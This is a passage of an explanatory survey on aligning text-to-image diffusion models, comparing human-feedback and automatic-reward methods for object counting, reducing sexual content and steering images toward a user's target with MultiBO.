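A model that always follows the number in the prompt scores 1, and one that ignores it scores about 0.5. For the rose, the test would compare "one blue rose" with "three blue roses" before and after training. If the score fell, HERO would have taught the model to draw one rose but made it worse at counting.

Hiranaka and colleagues tested transfer only for a preference for green or snowy scenery and for the avoidance of sexual content, not for other numbers, flowers or colours. Counting may transfer less easily than either, because favouring single objects is wrong for every prompt for two or more, while adding snow can improve many landscapes.

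### Twenty-seven thousand labels across many prompts

The earlier paper *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected labels that could teach the difference between numbers. It combined 25 objects with the numbers one to six, nine colours and eight backgrounds to make 2,774 prompts, such as "two green dogs on the table". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 27,528 images, and people marked each one as good or bad.

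| Type of prompt | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

Lee and colleagues adjusted the balance of good and bad labels, so these are not exact base success rates. They still conclude that the model was reliable on colours and backgrounds but performed poorly on numbers.

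They then trained a reward model, $r(x,c)$, to predict the label for image $x$ and prompt $c$. To get more out of each good label, they also generated false prompts for the same picture. A picture of a red dog came with "blue dog" and "green dog", for example, and the reward model had to identify the original prompt:

$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,c_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(r(x,c_j)/\tau\big)}$$

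Here $c_i$ is one of the candidate prompts and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability favours the highest score. One good label therefore also trains the reward model to treat several other descriptions as wrong. The same method works for numbers. HERO's training has no equivalent. This method made the reward model more accurate, including on objects missing from the labelled data.

Finally, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images, giving more weight to those with high rewards, and mixed in ordinary captioned pictures to protect image quality. Nine raters then compared the old and new models on 120 prompts, half of them with unfamiliar objects. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine said the new model matched the prompt better. Image quality declined slightly.

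Much of this gain did not require fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards. The selected images beat four random ones in 46% of cases by the same seven-vote standard, with no loss of quality. Compared directly with selection, the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better in 20% of cases and worse in 10%, but its images looked worse in 20% and better in 3%.

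The ratings combine numbers, colours and backgrounds, so they give no success rate for counting alone. The fine-tuned model could draw three, four or five wolves although the labelled data contained no wolves. However, Lee and colleagues say the counts were "not always perfect". They trained on every number from one to six and did not test larger ones.

HERO used about a fiftieth as many labels as Lee and colleagues, but for a single prompt. Lee and colleagues had roughly ten labels per prompt, and collecting 512 for each of their 2,774 prompts would take about 1.4 million. HERO therefore saves labelling for someone who wants many pictures of one scene. If the goal is a model that produces the requested number of objects in general, spreading labels over many prompts seems a better use of people's time.

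### Letting a program do the counting

For many such prompts, a program can now check whether the picture matches. GenEval, a widely used benchmark with 553 prompts, uses an object detector to find and count the objects in a picture and compare their colours and positions with the prompt. Its prompts specify at most four objects.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this check into a reward for training. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is a flow matching model. Such models resemble diffusion models but normally turn noise into an image with no further randomness, so Liu and colleagues first added random noise to the sampling steps, in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Reinforcement learning could then try out different results for the same prompt. For counting, the reward is

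$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{generated}}-N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

If the prompt specifies four giraffes, an image with four earns a reward of 1, one with three earns 0.75, and one with two or six earns 0.5. The program generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes images with above-average rewards more likely. In a group of four images showing two, three, four and six giraffes, the average is about 0.69, so training encourages the image with three as well as the correct one. Because of this partial credit, the model can improve even when no image in the group has the right number, whereas HERO can't learn from a batch without any good images.

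| GenEval test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colour of one object | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Separate colours for two objects | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Relative position | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| All six tests | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

No person labelled an image during this training, though people had already built the detector's training data. A later method, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 overall in 3,800 training steps, compared with Flow-GRPO's 5,600, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

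Liu and colleagues also ran transfer tests, which are missing for HERO's rose. After training on 60 types of object, the model's counting score on 20 other types rose from 0.53 to 0.86. When the training prompts specified only two, three or four objects, the score for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model evidently learned something about numbers that carried over to new cases, though it still got more than half of the five- and six-object prompts wrong.

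In the table, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored only 0.04 on relative position, where the prompts contain unusual combinations such as a bench to the left of a bear. The same model put HERO's black cat in a box correctly 42% of the time, probably because cats in boxes are a common subject for photographs. HERO raised that to 75%, which is useful, but improving one scene doesn't mean the model has become better at spatial relations.

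### When the program is wrong

Flow-GRPO's reward and its main test use the same detector, so some of the gain may come from pictures that suit this detector. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for numbers rose from 0.593 to 0.675 and the score for 2D spatial relations from 0.285 to 0.545. Both gains are clear, but the gain for numbers is much smaller than the rise from 0.50 to 0.95 on GenEval.

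Training on a narrow check can also damage what the check doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues normally penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model reached the same GenEval score, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 with the penalty.

GenEval has become less reliable as image models have improved. According to a summary of its successor, GenEval 2, on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, the original agreed well with people when it came out but has since drifted far from their judgements. GenEval's checker failed 227 of the images from *EPIC* (2026), which presents a way to control image generation without retraining, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those 227 to be correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but with a disagreement this large, small differences between scores near the top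 of GenEval are weak evidence of differences between the images.

### Counting in the image models of 2026

Recent models score around 0.90 on GenEval, so the best of them no longer have serious difficulty with small numbers of ordinary objects, though they still do with larger numbers. Yue and Vance tested five open models and had people count the objects in 3,088 images without seeing the prompts. When prompts asked for two to eight objects, the larger requested number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the image pairs whose counts differed. When prompts asked for 12 to 30, the best model, Qwen-Image, produced exactly the right number in 21% of its images, and FLUX.1-dev did so in none.

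The models failed in different ways on counts between 12 and 25. Qwen-Image still roughly followed the number, with an order score of 0.78, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.57, not clearly better than ignoring the number. But when Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion from a noisy image of the right number of objects in a grid, it drew the exact number in 59% of images, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. This suggests that the model could draw the objects but followed a layout in the initial noise far better than a number word in the prompt.

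Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, offer one explanation for why large numbers are so much harder. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ distinct objects and the model places $n$ objects at random. Two that land in the same place merge into one, and the expected number missing is roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

In an image with room for 100 objects, collisions would remove about half an object on average when ten are requested, and about four when thirty are. A grid avoids such collisions, and grids did best among the three layouts they specified in prompts. They don't claim collisions are the only cause, and the theory can't explain pictures with too many objects. They tested nine systems with numbers up to 100, and every system became much less accurate as the requested number rose. Some of the images from commercial systems date from early 2025, so the results are not a fair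 ranking of current products.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts for the newest commercial models. One specifies 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The "quantity" prompts also cover exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, and the "spatial" prompts include perspective drawing and unfolding solid shapes. Each score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture met every difficult requirement.

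| System | Quantity | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 |

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, drew each picture by writing a program. This approach did best on quantities, possibly because a program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, but the pictures were less attractive. Rewriting the prompt nearly doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score on quantities but lowered its score on spatial tasks. Rewriting also had mixed effects with GPT-4 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

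### What people can still add

A program could now judge most of the blue-rose task, since it only has to find one rose, check its colour and look for a vase. The other three tasks include conditions that are harder to write as rules, such as whether the cat's body passes through the cardboard or whether a railway line could carry a train. Vision-language models can attempt these questions, but their accuracy depends on how they are asked. Hu and colleagues found that a model's direct answers to 117 difficult questions agreed with people's 68.4% of the time. When the program first had to mark the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each object, agreement rose to 91.5%. This took an average of about 60 model queries per image.

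People are slow at counting crowds. Yue and Vance paid ten cents per image, which came to $12 to $38 an hour, so each count took about 10 to 30 seconds. 512 counts would take between one and a half and four hours, compared with five minutes for the rose. People also often disagree, and two people's first counts of the same generated crowd matched in only 50% to 82% of cases.

Even so, only people can show whether the automatic counter is accurate. Grounding DINO, a popular detector, counted fewer objects in one model's pictures when the prompt specified 25 than when it specified 12, while people counted more. A model trained on that detector's counts could learn to draw the wrong number of objects. Wadhwa and colleagues found that replacing their group of three detectors with any one of them changed the overall score by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

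Checking a counting program takes far fewer labels than training a model on counts made by people. Hu and colleagues validated their whole evaluation with 365 questions, each answered by three people. For a model trained on automatic rewards, the most useful pictures to check are those the counting program accepted after training, because they will show any mistakes the model has learned to exploit. If people examine 300 of these and find no errors, the share of wrongly accepted pictures is probably below 1%.

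## Reducing sexual content

Whether an image is too sexual depends on who will see it and where, so it is harder to judge than whether the image shows the right number of objects. Yang et al. and Hiranaka et al. both tried to make Stable Diffusion produce fewer sexual images, using the same 14 suggestive prompts. With about 500 judgements, HERO raised the share of safe images on these prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. Newer methods need no human labels and cover far more prompts, so a little human feedback is now most useful for deciding what those methods should treat as unsafe and for checking their results.

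### Agreeing on what counts as unsafe

Labelling images as "unsafe" requires a rule that settles cases such as swimwear, a bare back or a classical statue. Yang and colleagues had one person label the images and another check the labels, because they expected judgements of image safety to vary little. That expectation seems reasonable for outright pornography.

Studies with more varied raters give some reason to doubt that people agree about milder images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that demographic groups differed in how harmful they considered the same pairs of image and text. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated 1,000 images generated from prompts meant to produce harmful pictures. They consistently rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, and the size of the gap varied between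 groups. A label therefore depends partly on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collects ratings of both, each on a scale from 0 to 4. These studies cover many kinds of harm, so they don't show how much people disagree about nudity.

Automatic detectors also have a built-in rule about what to count. NudeNet, which much of this research uses, detects exposed feet, bellies and armpits as well as breasts and genitals, so an ordinary beach photograph could add several detections to the total. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) ran NudeNet on images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. It found 646 exposed body parts, of which 342 were feet, bellies or armpits.

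Learning from labels also requires people to look at examples of the failure. At the base success rate of 57.5%, a person who labels 1,000 images from the suggestive prompts sees about 425 unsafe ones. Some people will not want to do this, and their standards may differ from those of the people who are willing. Unsafe images are much rarer on ordinary prompts, so labellers spend most of their time on acceptable images, as they did with rare watermarks. Many countries make it a crime to create examples of the most serious failure, sexual images of children.

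### Average rates and the worst case

Safety also has to hold for prompts that nobody thought to include in training. Let $q(c)$ be the share of requests that use prompt $c$, and $u(c)$ the share of unsafe images that the prompt produces. The average and the worst case are

$$\bar u=\sum_c q(c)\,u(c),\qquad u_{\max}=\max_c u(c)$$

If the test prompts resemble real requests, the average rate of explicit images is a fair guide to the risk that someone who types an innocent or ambiguous prompt will get one. Someone who wants explicit images can keep trying prompts until one works, so the rate on the worst prompt matters more in that case. That rate can be much higher than the average. An average of 13% over 14 prompts could mean 13% on each, or 91% on two and 0% on the other twelve.

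Measuring the worst case also takes many more labels. If a person checks 1,000 images and finds no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But with 14 prompts, that is only about 71 images per prompt, so the failure rate on any one prompt could still be as high as 4%. Showing that every prompt's failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 42,000 images, or nearly six hours of labeling at half a second per image.

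### D3PO's test

D3PO's safety test used short prompts such as "ambiguous beauty", "provocative art" and "whispers of desire", which can produce either ordinary or explicit pictures. As in the hand test, the annotator tagged the bad images in sets of seven that shared initial noise. Ten training rounds of 1,000 images required 10,000 judgements, twice as many as the hand test, plus the second person's checks.

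The early labels were probably more productive than those for hands. If a share $p$ of images is acceptable and the images are independent, a set of seven contains on average

$$7\times6\times p(1-p)$$

pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable image. This gives about 10 pairs at a base success rate of 57.5% and about 4 at the 11.9% rate for hands. The shared initial noise probably lowers both figures. As training succeeds the pairs run out, and at 99% safe images a set yields fewer than one pair on average.

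Yang and colleagues plotted the safety rate over the ten rounds and wrote that the fine-tuned model "consistently produced safe images". Their published samples contain no explicit content. This is encouraging, but they trained and tested on the same 14 prompts. The model might have learned what to draw for "whispers of desire" without becoming safer on prompts outside the training set.

### HERO's test

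Hiranaka and colleagues tested this kind of transfer. They trained the model on the single prompt "sexy", marking images without sexual content as good, and then generated images from D3PO's 14 prompts. Of the trained model's images, 87.0% were safe, compared with 57.5% of the original model's. They say the training used about 500 judgements, close to the 512 they used for tasks such as the blue rose. They don't say how many final images there were or who judged them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either rate.

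Avoiding nudity should transfer more easily than counting, because a clothed figure is acceptable for all 14 of these prompts. The prompts are also similar to the training prompt. One is "sexy pose", and most of the others are near-synonyms. The test therefore shows that training on one prompt can carry over to similar ones. It doesn't cover nudity that appears in response to quite different requests, such as a beach scene or a figure from mythology.

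As in HERO's other tests, the images were generated from noise close to the noise behind images the evaluator had approved, in this case for the prompt "sexy". Noise that had produced a clothed portrait for one prompt might favour clothed portraits for another. Hiranaka and colleagues did not repeat the safety test with ordinary random noise, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the new weights.

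The remaining 13% is also a high rate for a deployed service. If a program shows four independent images at a time, the chance that at least one is unsafe is $1-0.87^4$, or about 43%, compared with 89% before training. HERO reduced the number of unsafe images by about 70%, but a user who tries several prompts will probably still see one. Hiranaka and colleagues did not report which prompts produced the failures.

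More rounds of labeling might reduce the 13%, but HERO only makes acceptable images more common, so the model may still be able to generate unsafe ones.

HERO used about a twentieth as many judgements as D3PO, but their results aren't directly comparable because D3PO trained on all 14 prompts, while HERO trained on one and had to transfer what it learned. D3PO may well have ended with a higher safety rate on the 14 prompts.

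### Replacing the labels with machine-made pairs

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used no human labels. The method was originally called SafetyDPO, and some later papers still use that name. A language model writes unsafe prompts about 723 concepts in seven categories, such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. It then rewrites each prompt to remove the unsafe part while keeping the rest of the scene, and the diffusion model generates an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, with 15,690 used for training and 8,000 for testing.

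AlignGuard trains on the pairs with the image version of DPO. If $c^u$ and $c^s$ are the unsafe and safe prompts, and $x^u$ and $x^s$ are the images, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}(x^s\succ x^u\mid c^u)+L_{\text{DPO}}(x^s\succ x^u\mid c^s)$$

The first term trains the model to draw the safe image even when the prompt is unsafe. On its own, this rewards the model for ignoring the prompt, so the second term trains it to draw the safe image for the safe prompt. Without the second term, 16% of images on the test prompts were unsafe, compared with 7% for the full method, and images matched harmless captions less well. Using a plain black image as the preferred image left 21% unsafe. A safe image of the same scene probably works better because it differs from the unsafe image mainly in the part that the model should avoid.

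The researchers trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each of the seven categories. To merge the sets, they ran a sample of 100 unsafe prompts and, for each unit, kept the version from the set that responded most strongly to the most prompts. On the sexual test prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 54% to 7% with the merged weights, and to 16% with a single set trained on all seven categories.

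These results are for all the test prompts combined, measured with NudeNet and Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. People wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, and AlignGuard was not trained on either set.

| Model | AlignGuard's own test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% |
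| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% |

Weights trained only on the "hate" category reduced unsafe images on sexual prompts to 11%, compared with 16% for weights trained on sexual content, which supports HERO's finding that safety can transfer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features and that some hateful prompts contain sexual slurs. The model may also have learned to generate milder images in general.

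They also tried training on less data. With a tenth of the pairs, 10% of images were unsafe, but with a quarter or a half, 16% or 17% were. Because adding pairs didn't consistently reduce unsafe images, it is hard to say how many are needed to make the model safe. Images matched harmless captions much less closely at all three smaller sizes, so the full dataset may have done more to preserve the model's ordinary abilities than to make it safe.

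Other researchers have found AlignGuard less effective. Kumar and colleagues report that 20.7% of its images for I2P's sexual prompts were inappropriate, compared with 60.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested the version for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on five sets of prompts, most of them designed to get around safeguards. On average, 36.5% of the prompts produced an unsafe image. In AlignGuard's own tests of deliberate misuse, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were between 7% and 12%. The model versions and detectors differ, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a low average rate of unsafe images on standard prompts evidently doesn't guarantee safety against a determined user.

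### Damage to harmless prompts

A model can pass a safety test because it has become bad at generating images of any kind. Liu and colleagues showed this when they used an earlier method, UCE, to erase all 723 concepts at once. Only 2% of the edited model's images were unsafe on AlignGuard's test prompts, but its score for matching harmless captions fell from 33.5 to 3.1, meaning the images had little to do with the text.

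Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hiranaka and colleagues reported how their safety training affected images generated from harmless prompts. Hiranaka and colleagues measured image quality and diversity for HERO's other tasks, but not for this one. Training on "sexy" might affect pictures of swimmers, dancers or nursing mothers, and a few hundred images from such prompts would have been enough to reveal a serious problem.

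How much harm a safety method appears to do also depends on the measure. Yousaf and colleagues examined methods that seemed almost harmless on two common scores. FID compares a collection of generated images with real photographs, and CLIPScore rates how well a picture fits its text overall. They then used TIFA, in which a vision-language model answers specific questions about each picture, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. A method called DES improved the FID score slightly and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food.

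DES changes the text encoder, and Yousaf and colleagues found that this pushed harmless prompts closer together, making them harder for the image model to distinguish. Accuracy fell most in the categories where prompts had moved closest together. D3PO and HERO do not change the text encoder, so they would not cause this particular damage. AlignGuard also reduced accuracy, lowering the TIFA score on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 79.1 to 75.9.

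Kumar and colleagues tried to protect ordinary abilities by training on harmless and unsafe prompts together. Their reward needs neither labels nor image pairs. Researchers write some short descriptions of safe and unsafe content, and the program turns them into a direction $v$, pointing from unsafe towards safe, in a space that represents both text and pictures. For an unsafe prompt, the reward is

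$$r=\cos\left(z_{\text{image}},\;z_{\text{prompt}}+0.5\,v\right)$$

where each $z$ is the position of the image or prompt in that space. The best-scoring picture is one that fits a safer version of the request. Detections by NudeNet on I2P fell from 646 to 31. The score on GenEval rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but the training included similar prompts. FID on everyday captions became worse, rising from 37.4 to 52.3, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated images. GenEval covers only objects, counts, colours and positions, so errors in other things that TIFA checks, such as food, materials and activities, may have gone unnoticed.

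### Using human feedback to set the rule

A few hundred judgements can't protect as broadly as these methods. AlignGuard trained on prompts about 723 concepts, while D3PO used 14 prompts and HERO used one. No test compares all three, since neither human-feedback method has results on I2P. But 13% of HERO's images were still unsafe on mild, ambiguous phrases, compared with 7% of AlignGuard's on openly sexual prompts.

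The automatic methods still depend on someone's idea of what is unsafe. In AlignGuard, the rule comes from the instructions to the language model, which ask for a version without any "negative, hateful, violent, sexual, or offensive content". That might suit a children's drawing app, but a museum or a publisher of medical textbooks would need a different rule. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the rule comes from the short descriptions. Both rules are written in words, and it isn't obvious which pictures they will exclude until people look at some.

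A company that wants to use NudeNet to judge its model can check the detector against human labels. With about 400 labelled images, it could estimate, to within five percentage points, how often the detector agrees with its staff, and see whether bare feet were the main source of disagreement. The most informative images to label are borderline ones and a sample of those the detector passed as safe. If the detector is too crude, the company could use the same labels to train a small reward model to filter or guide the output, as Yoon and colleagues did for watermarks. Several people should label the same images, because one person's labels can only show whether the detector agrees with that person.

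## MultiBO: reaching an image a user has in mind with about fifty questions

Someone who wants a picture of the street where they grew up can describe only part of the image they have in mind, whereas a company can write down most of what it wants a safety filter to exclude. After several rounds of rewording the prompt, the picture may be close, but with the houses too narrow and the lamp post in the wrong place. If the person can't find words to fix this, they can supply the missing information only by choosing which of several new attempts is closer.

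*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiBO, which shows a user four variants of an image and asks which is closest to the target image they have in mind. MultiBO uses the answer to decide which four to generate next, without changing the diffusion model's weights. After 50 rounds, outside raters chose its images as closest to the target in at least 69% of their judgements.

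### Predicting satisfaction from a few answers

Let $\phi$ be a list of numbers that controls how the program alters the image, and $f(\phi)$ the user's satisfaction with the result. The program must find the $\phi$ with the highest $f$, but it has no formula for $f$, and every test requires the user's attention. Bayesian optimisation, a method for such problems, maintains a prediction of $f$ for every possible $\phi$ and uses it to choose which $\phi$ to test next.

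The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, which treats the satisfaction values at different settings as draws from one joint bell curve. A function called the kernel, $k(\phi,\phi')$, specifies how closely the values at two settings go together, and it is usually high for similar settings. Suppose for now that the user can give numerical scores, and let $y$ be the scores for the settings tried so far. The prediction for a new setting is a bell curve with this mean and variance:

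$$\mu(\phi)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(\phi)=k(\phi,\phi)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

$\mathbf{K}$ contains the kernel values between the settings already tried, and $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between the new setting and each of them. If the user has scored one setting at 2, the predicted score for a similar setting, with a kernel value of 0.8, is 1.6 with a variance of 0.36. For a very different setting, with a kernel value of 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 with a variance of 0.99, because the user's score provides almost no information about it.

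An acquisition rule then picks the next setting. MultiBO uses expected improvement, where $f^*$ is the best value so far:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(f(\phi)-f^*,\,0\big)\right]$$

A setting can have a high expected improvement because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is uncertain enough that the setting could turn out much better. In the example, the expected improvement is about 0.09 for the similar setting and 0.01 for the different one, so the program would test the similar one next. After a few more tests near that setting, the uncertainty there would shrink, and the different setting could become the better choice.

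People are poor at giving consistent scores, so preferential Bayesian optimisation asks them to choose between options instead. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2005 how to fit a Gaussian process to choices between pairs. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) describes design tools that grew out of this idea. One combined many image adjustments into a single slider and used people's preferences to refine its range, and another let people pick from a gallery. The paper notes that such methods often work poorly when there are many numbers to adjust, which is a serious problem for image generation.

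### Learning from a choice among four

MultiBO extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two images to $K$. The probability that the user picks image $w$ is

$$P(w\mid f)=\frac{e^{f(\phi_w)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(\phi_j)}}$$

With $K=2$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The program multiplies these probabilities over all rounds, combines them with the Gaussian process's initial assumptions, and finds the satisfaction values that best fit the user's choices. The distribution of plausible values has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with a bell curve centred on those values.

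The user can also select several images that seem equally good or that each get something right. Rajagopalan and colleagues give a second formula for this case. They say that it reduces to the first when the user selects only one image, but the two formulas agree only if the user has to pick exactly one. For example, if two images both have a satisfaction value of 0, the first formula gives each a probability of 1/2, while the second gives 1/3 to each image alone and 1/3 to both together.

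Expected improvement identifies one promising setting, but the program needs four, and finding the best set of four jointly would take too much computation. MultiBO therefore draws a line from the best setting so far, $\hat\phi$, to the one with the highest expected improvement, $\phi_{\mathrm{EI}}$, and places the candidates along it:

$$\phi_i=\hat\phi+\gamma_i\,(\phi_{\mathrm{EI}}-\hat\phi)+\delta_i,\qquad 0\le\gamma_i\le1$$

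Candidates near the start of the line refine what the user already likes, and those near the end explore. The random changes $\delta_i$ keep the four images from looking too similar. They mostly follow the directions in which predicted satisfaction changes fastest, and the number of these directions can grow or shrink as the user answers more questions.

### Warping the attention features

Fifty choices among four images convey at most 100 bits of information. The latent contains about 16,000 numbers, too many for 100 bits to determine, so MultiBO must adjust far fewer variables.

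It finds one in self-attention, the part of the network that lets each position in the image draw on other positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every position. How well one position's query matches a second position's key determines how much of the second position's value the first takes in. Queries and keys mainly affect layout, while values affect colour and texture.

MultiBO distorts these arrays as if they were pictures. An affine transformation shifts, rotates, stretches or slants the whole array, then a thin-plate spline bends it smoothly around nine control points. The affine transformation takes six numbers and the spline about eighteen, so if all the arrays share one warp, the user's choices have to determine about 24 numbers. The choices would then provide about four bits per number, enough in principle to narrow each to a sixteenth of its range.

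The program applies the warp in the first fifth of the denoising steps, and the remaining steps turn the distorted layout into a clean picture. In SDXL, warping attention layers 1 to 24 destroyed the picture's structure, while warping layers 64 to 70 barely changed it, so Rajagopalan and colleagues warped layers 34 to 64.

### An invented round

Suppose the person recreating their childhood street sees four variants. The lamp post is in the middle in A, slightly to the left in B, far to the left in C and to the right in D. Based on earlier answers, the program predicts satisfaction values of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The formula turns these into probabilities of about 43%, 26%, 16% and 16%.

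The person picks C. Each prediction gets a push equal to its outcome (1 if picked, 0 if not) minus its predicted probability, which is +0.84 for C, −0.43 for A, −0.26 for B and −0.16 for D. The kernel raises the predictions for similar settings along with C's, including some the person has never seen. If the person had picked A, which the program had rated most likely, A's push would have been only +0.57.

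Suppose C shifts the lamp post by −0.4 and the highest expected improvement is now at −0.6. If the candidates are evenly spaced, the next four images would have shifts of −0.40, −0.47, −0.53 and −0.60, plus small random changes to other things such as the width of the houses. The person picks again, and the process repeats.

### How close the images came

Rajagopalan and colleagues took prompts and target images from public collections, including Pick-a-Pic and GenEval. For each test, a person chose a target and a similar starting image that further prompting could not easily turn into the target. MultiBO then ran for 50 rounds on SDXL, with three random seeds per target.

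Rajagopalan and colleagues compared MultiBO with five other methods. Diffusion-DPO and IterComp fine-tune the model on preference data. DNO optimises the noise to raise a reward, DAS keeps and resamples the most promising of several partly denoised images, and DEMON (Yeh and colleagues) selects the noise added during denoising. These methods are normally used to produce images that people in general like, so they also ran DEMON and MultiBO with automatic measures of similarity to the target. As an upper limit, they used L2 guidance, which has direct access to the target.

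The table gives two measures of closeness. CLIP similarity mainly reflects content and style, and higher is better. LPIPS compares finer visual features, and lower is better.

| Method | What steered the image | CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 guidance | The target itself | 0.981 | 0.196 |
| MultiBO | A person's choices | 0.936 | 0.550 |
| MultiBO | CLIP similarity to the target | 0.925 | 0.648 |
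| MultiBO | LPIPS distance to the target | 0.911 | 0.592 |
| DEMON | LPIPS distance to the target | 0.910 | 0.591 |
| DNO | PickScore | 0.883 | 0.645 |
| DAS | PickScore | 0.876 | 0.663 |
| IterComp | General preference data | 0.854 | 0.699 |
| Diffusion-DPO | General preference data | 0.837 | 0.754 |

The comparison omits the starting images, so the table doesn't show how much the 50 rounds improved them. IterComp roughly indicates what a model achieves from the prompt alone. MultiBO closed about two thirds of the gap between IterComp and the upper limit on CLIP similarity, but less than a third on LPIPS, so its images matched the target's general content and style much better than its details.

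Surprisingly, a person did better than the automatic scorers on the scorers' own measures. Rajagopalan and colleagues take this as evidence that people notice things the measures miss. That may be true, but a program that always picks the image with the highest CLIP similarity should be hard to beat on that measure. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the paper doesn't report margins of error, the number of targets, or how many people made the choices.

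The people choosing may also have favoured attractive images over ones closer to the target. MultiBO's images averaged 6.67 on an automatic aesthetic scale, compared with 6.22 for the near-copies of the target that L2 guidance produced.

Thirty volunteers then compared the final images from eight methods and picked the two closest to the target. The closest counted as rank 1, the second closest as 2 and the rest as 3. MultiBO's average rank was 1.31, so it came first at least 69% of the time. MultiBO steered by LPIPS averaged 2.36, and the other six methods were between 2.67 and 2.98. The volunteers largely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rajagopalan and colleagues also report a "win rate" of 70.8% for MultiBO, but they don't define the term, and the eight methods' rates total 151%.

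Five of the eight methods had no information about the target, so MultiBO's lead over them was expected. The fairest comparison was with a version of DEMON that also used a person's choices, as rewards of +1 or −1. It averaged 2.67, and its progress stalled after about 30 rounds. With LPIPS as the scorer, DEMON and MultiBO had done equally well, so MultiBO's advantage probably comes from learning more from a small number of human answers.

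Keeping the list of adjustments short also helped. When MultiBO searched 100 directions in the latent instead of the shorter list of warps, CLIP similarity fell to 0.801 and LPIPS rose to 0.673.

### Two, four or ten images per question

With the same 50 questions, choosing from four images worked much better than choosing from two. CLIP similarity to the target was 0.94 with four images and 0.81 with two, and LPIPS, where lower is better, was 0.55 with four and 0.68 with two. The two-image results were no closer to the target on CLIP similarity than those of Diffusion-DPO, which had no information about the target.

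This comparison favours larger sets, because someone who answers 50 questions sees 200 images in sets of four but only 100 in pairs. A choice from four conveys at most two bits and a choice from two at most one, so both convey at most half a bit per image viewed. A fairer test would allow 100 questions with two images each. Rajagopalan and colleagues did not report one, so the result shows that sets of four reduce the number of questions, but not that they reduce the number of images viewed or the computation needed.

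Sets of more than four images helped little or made results worse. Six images gave an LPIPS of 0.54, hardly better than four, and ten gave 0.64. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people choose less reliably when they have too many options.

### Waiting, fixed targets and missing objects

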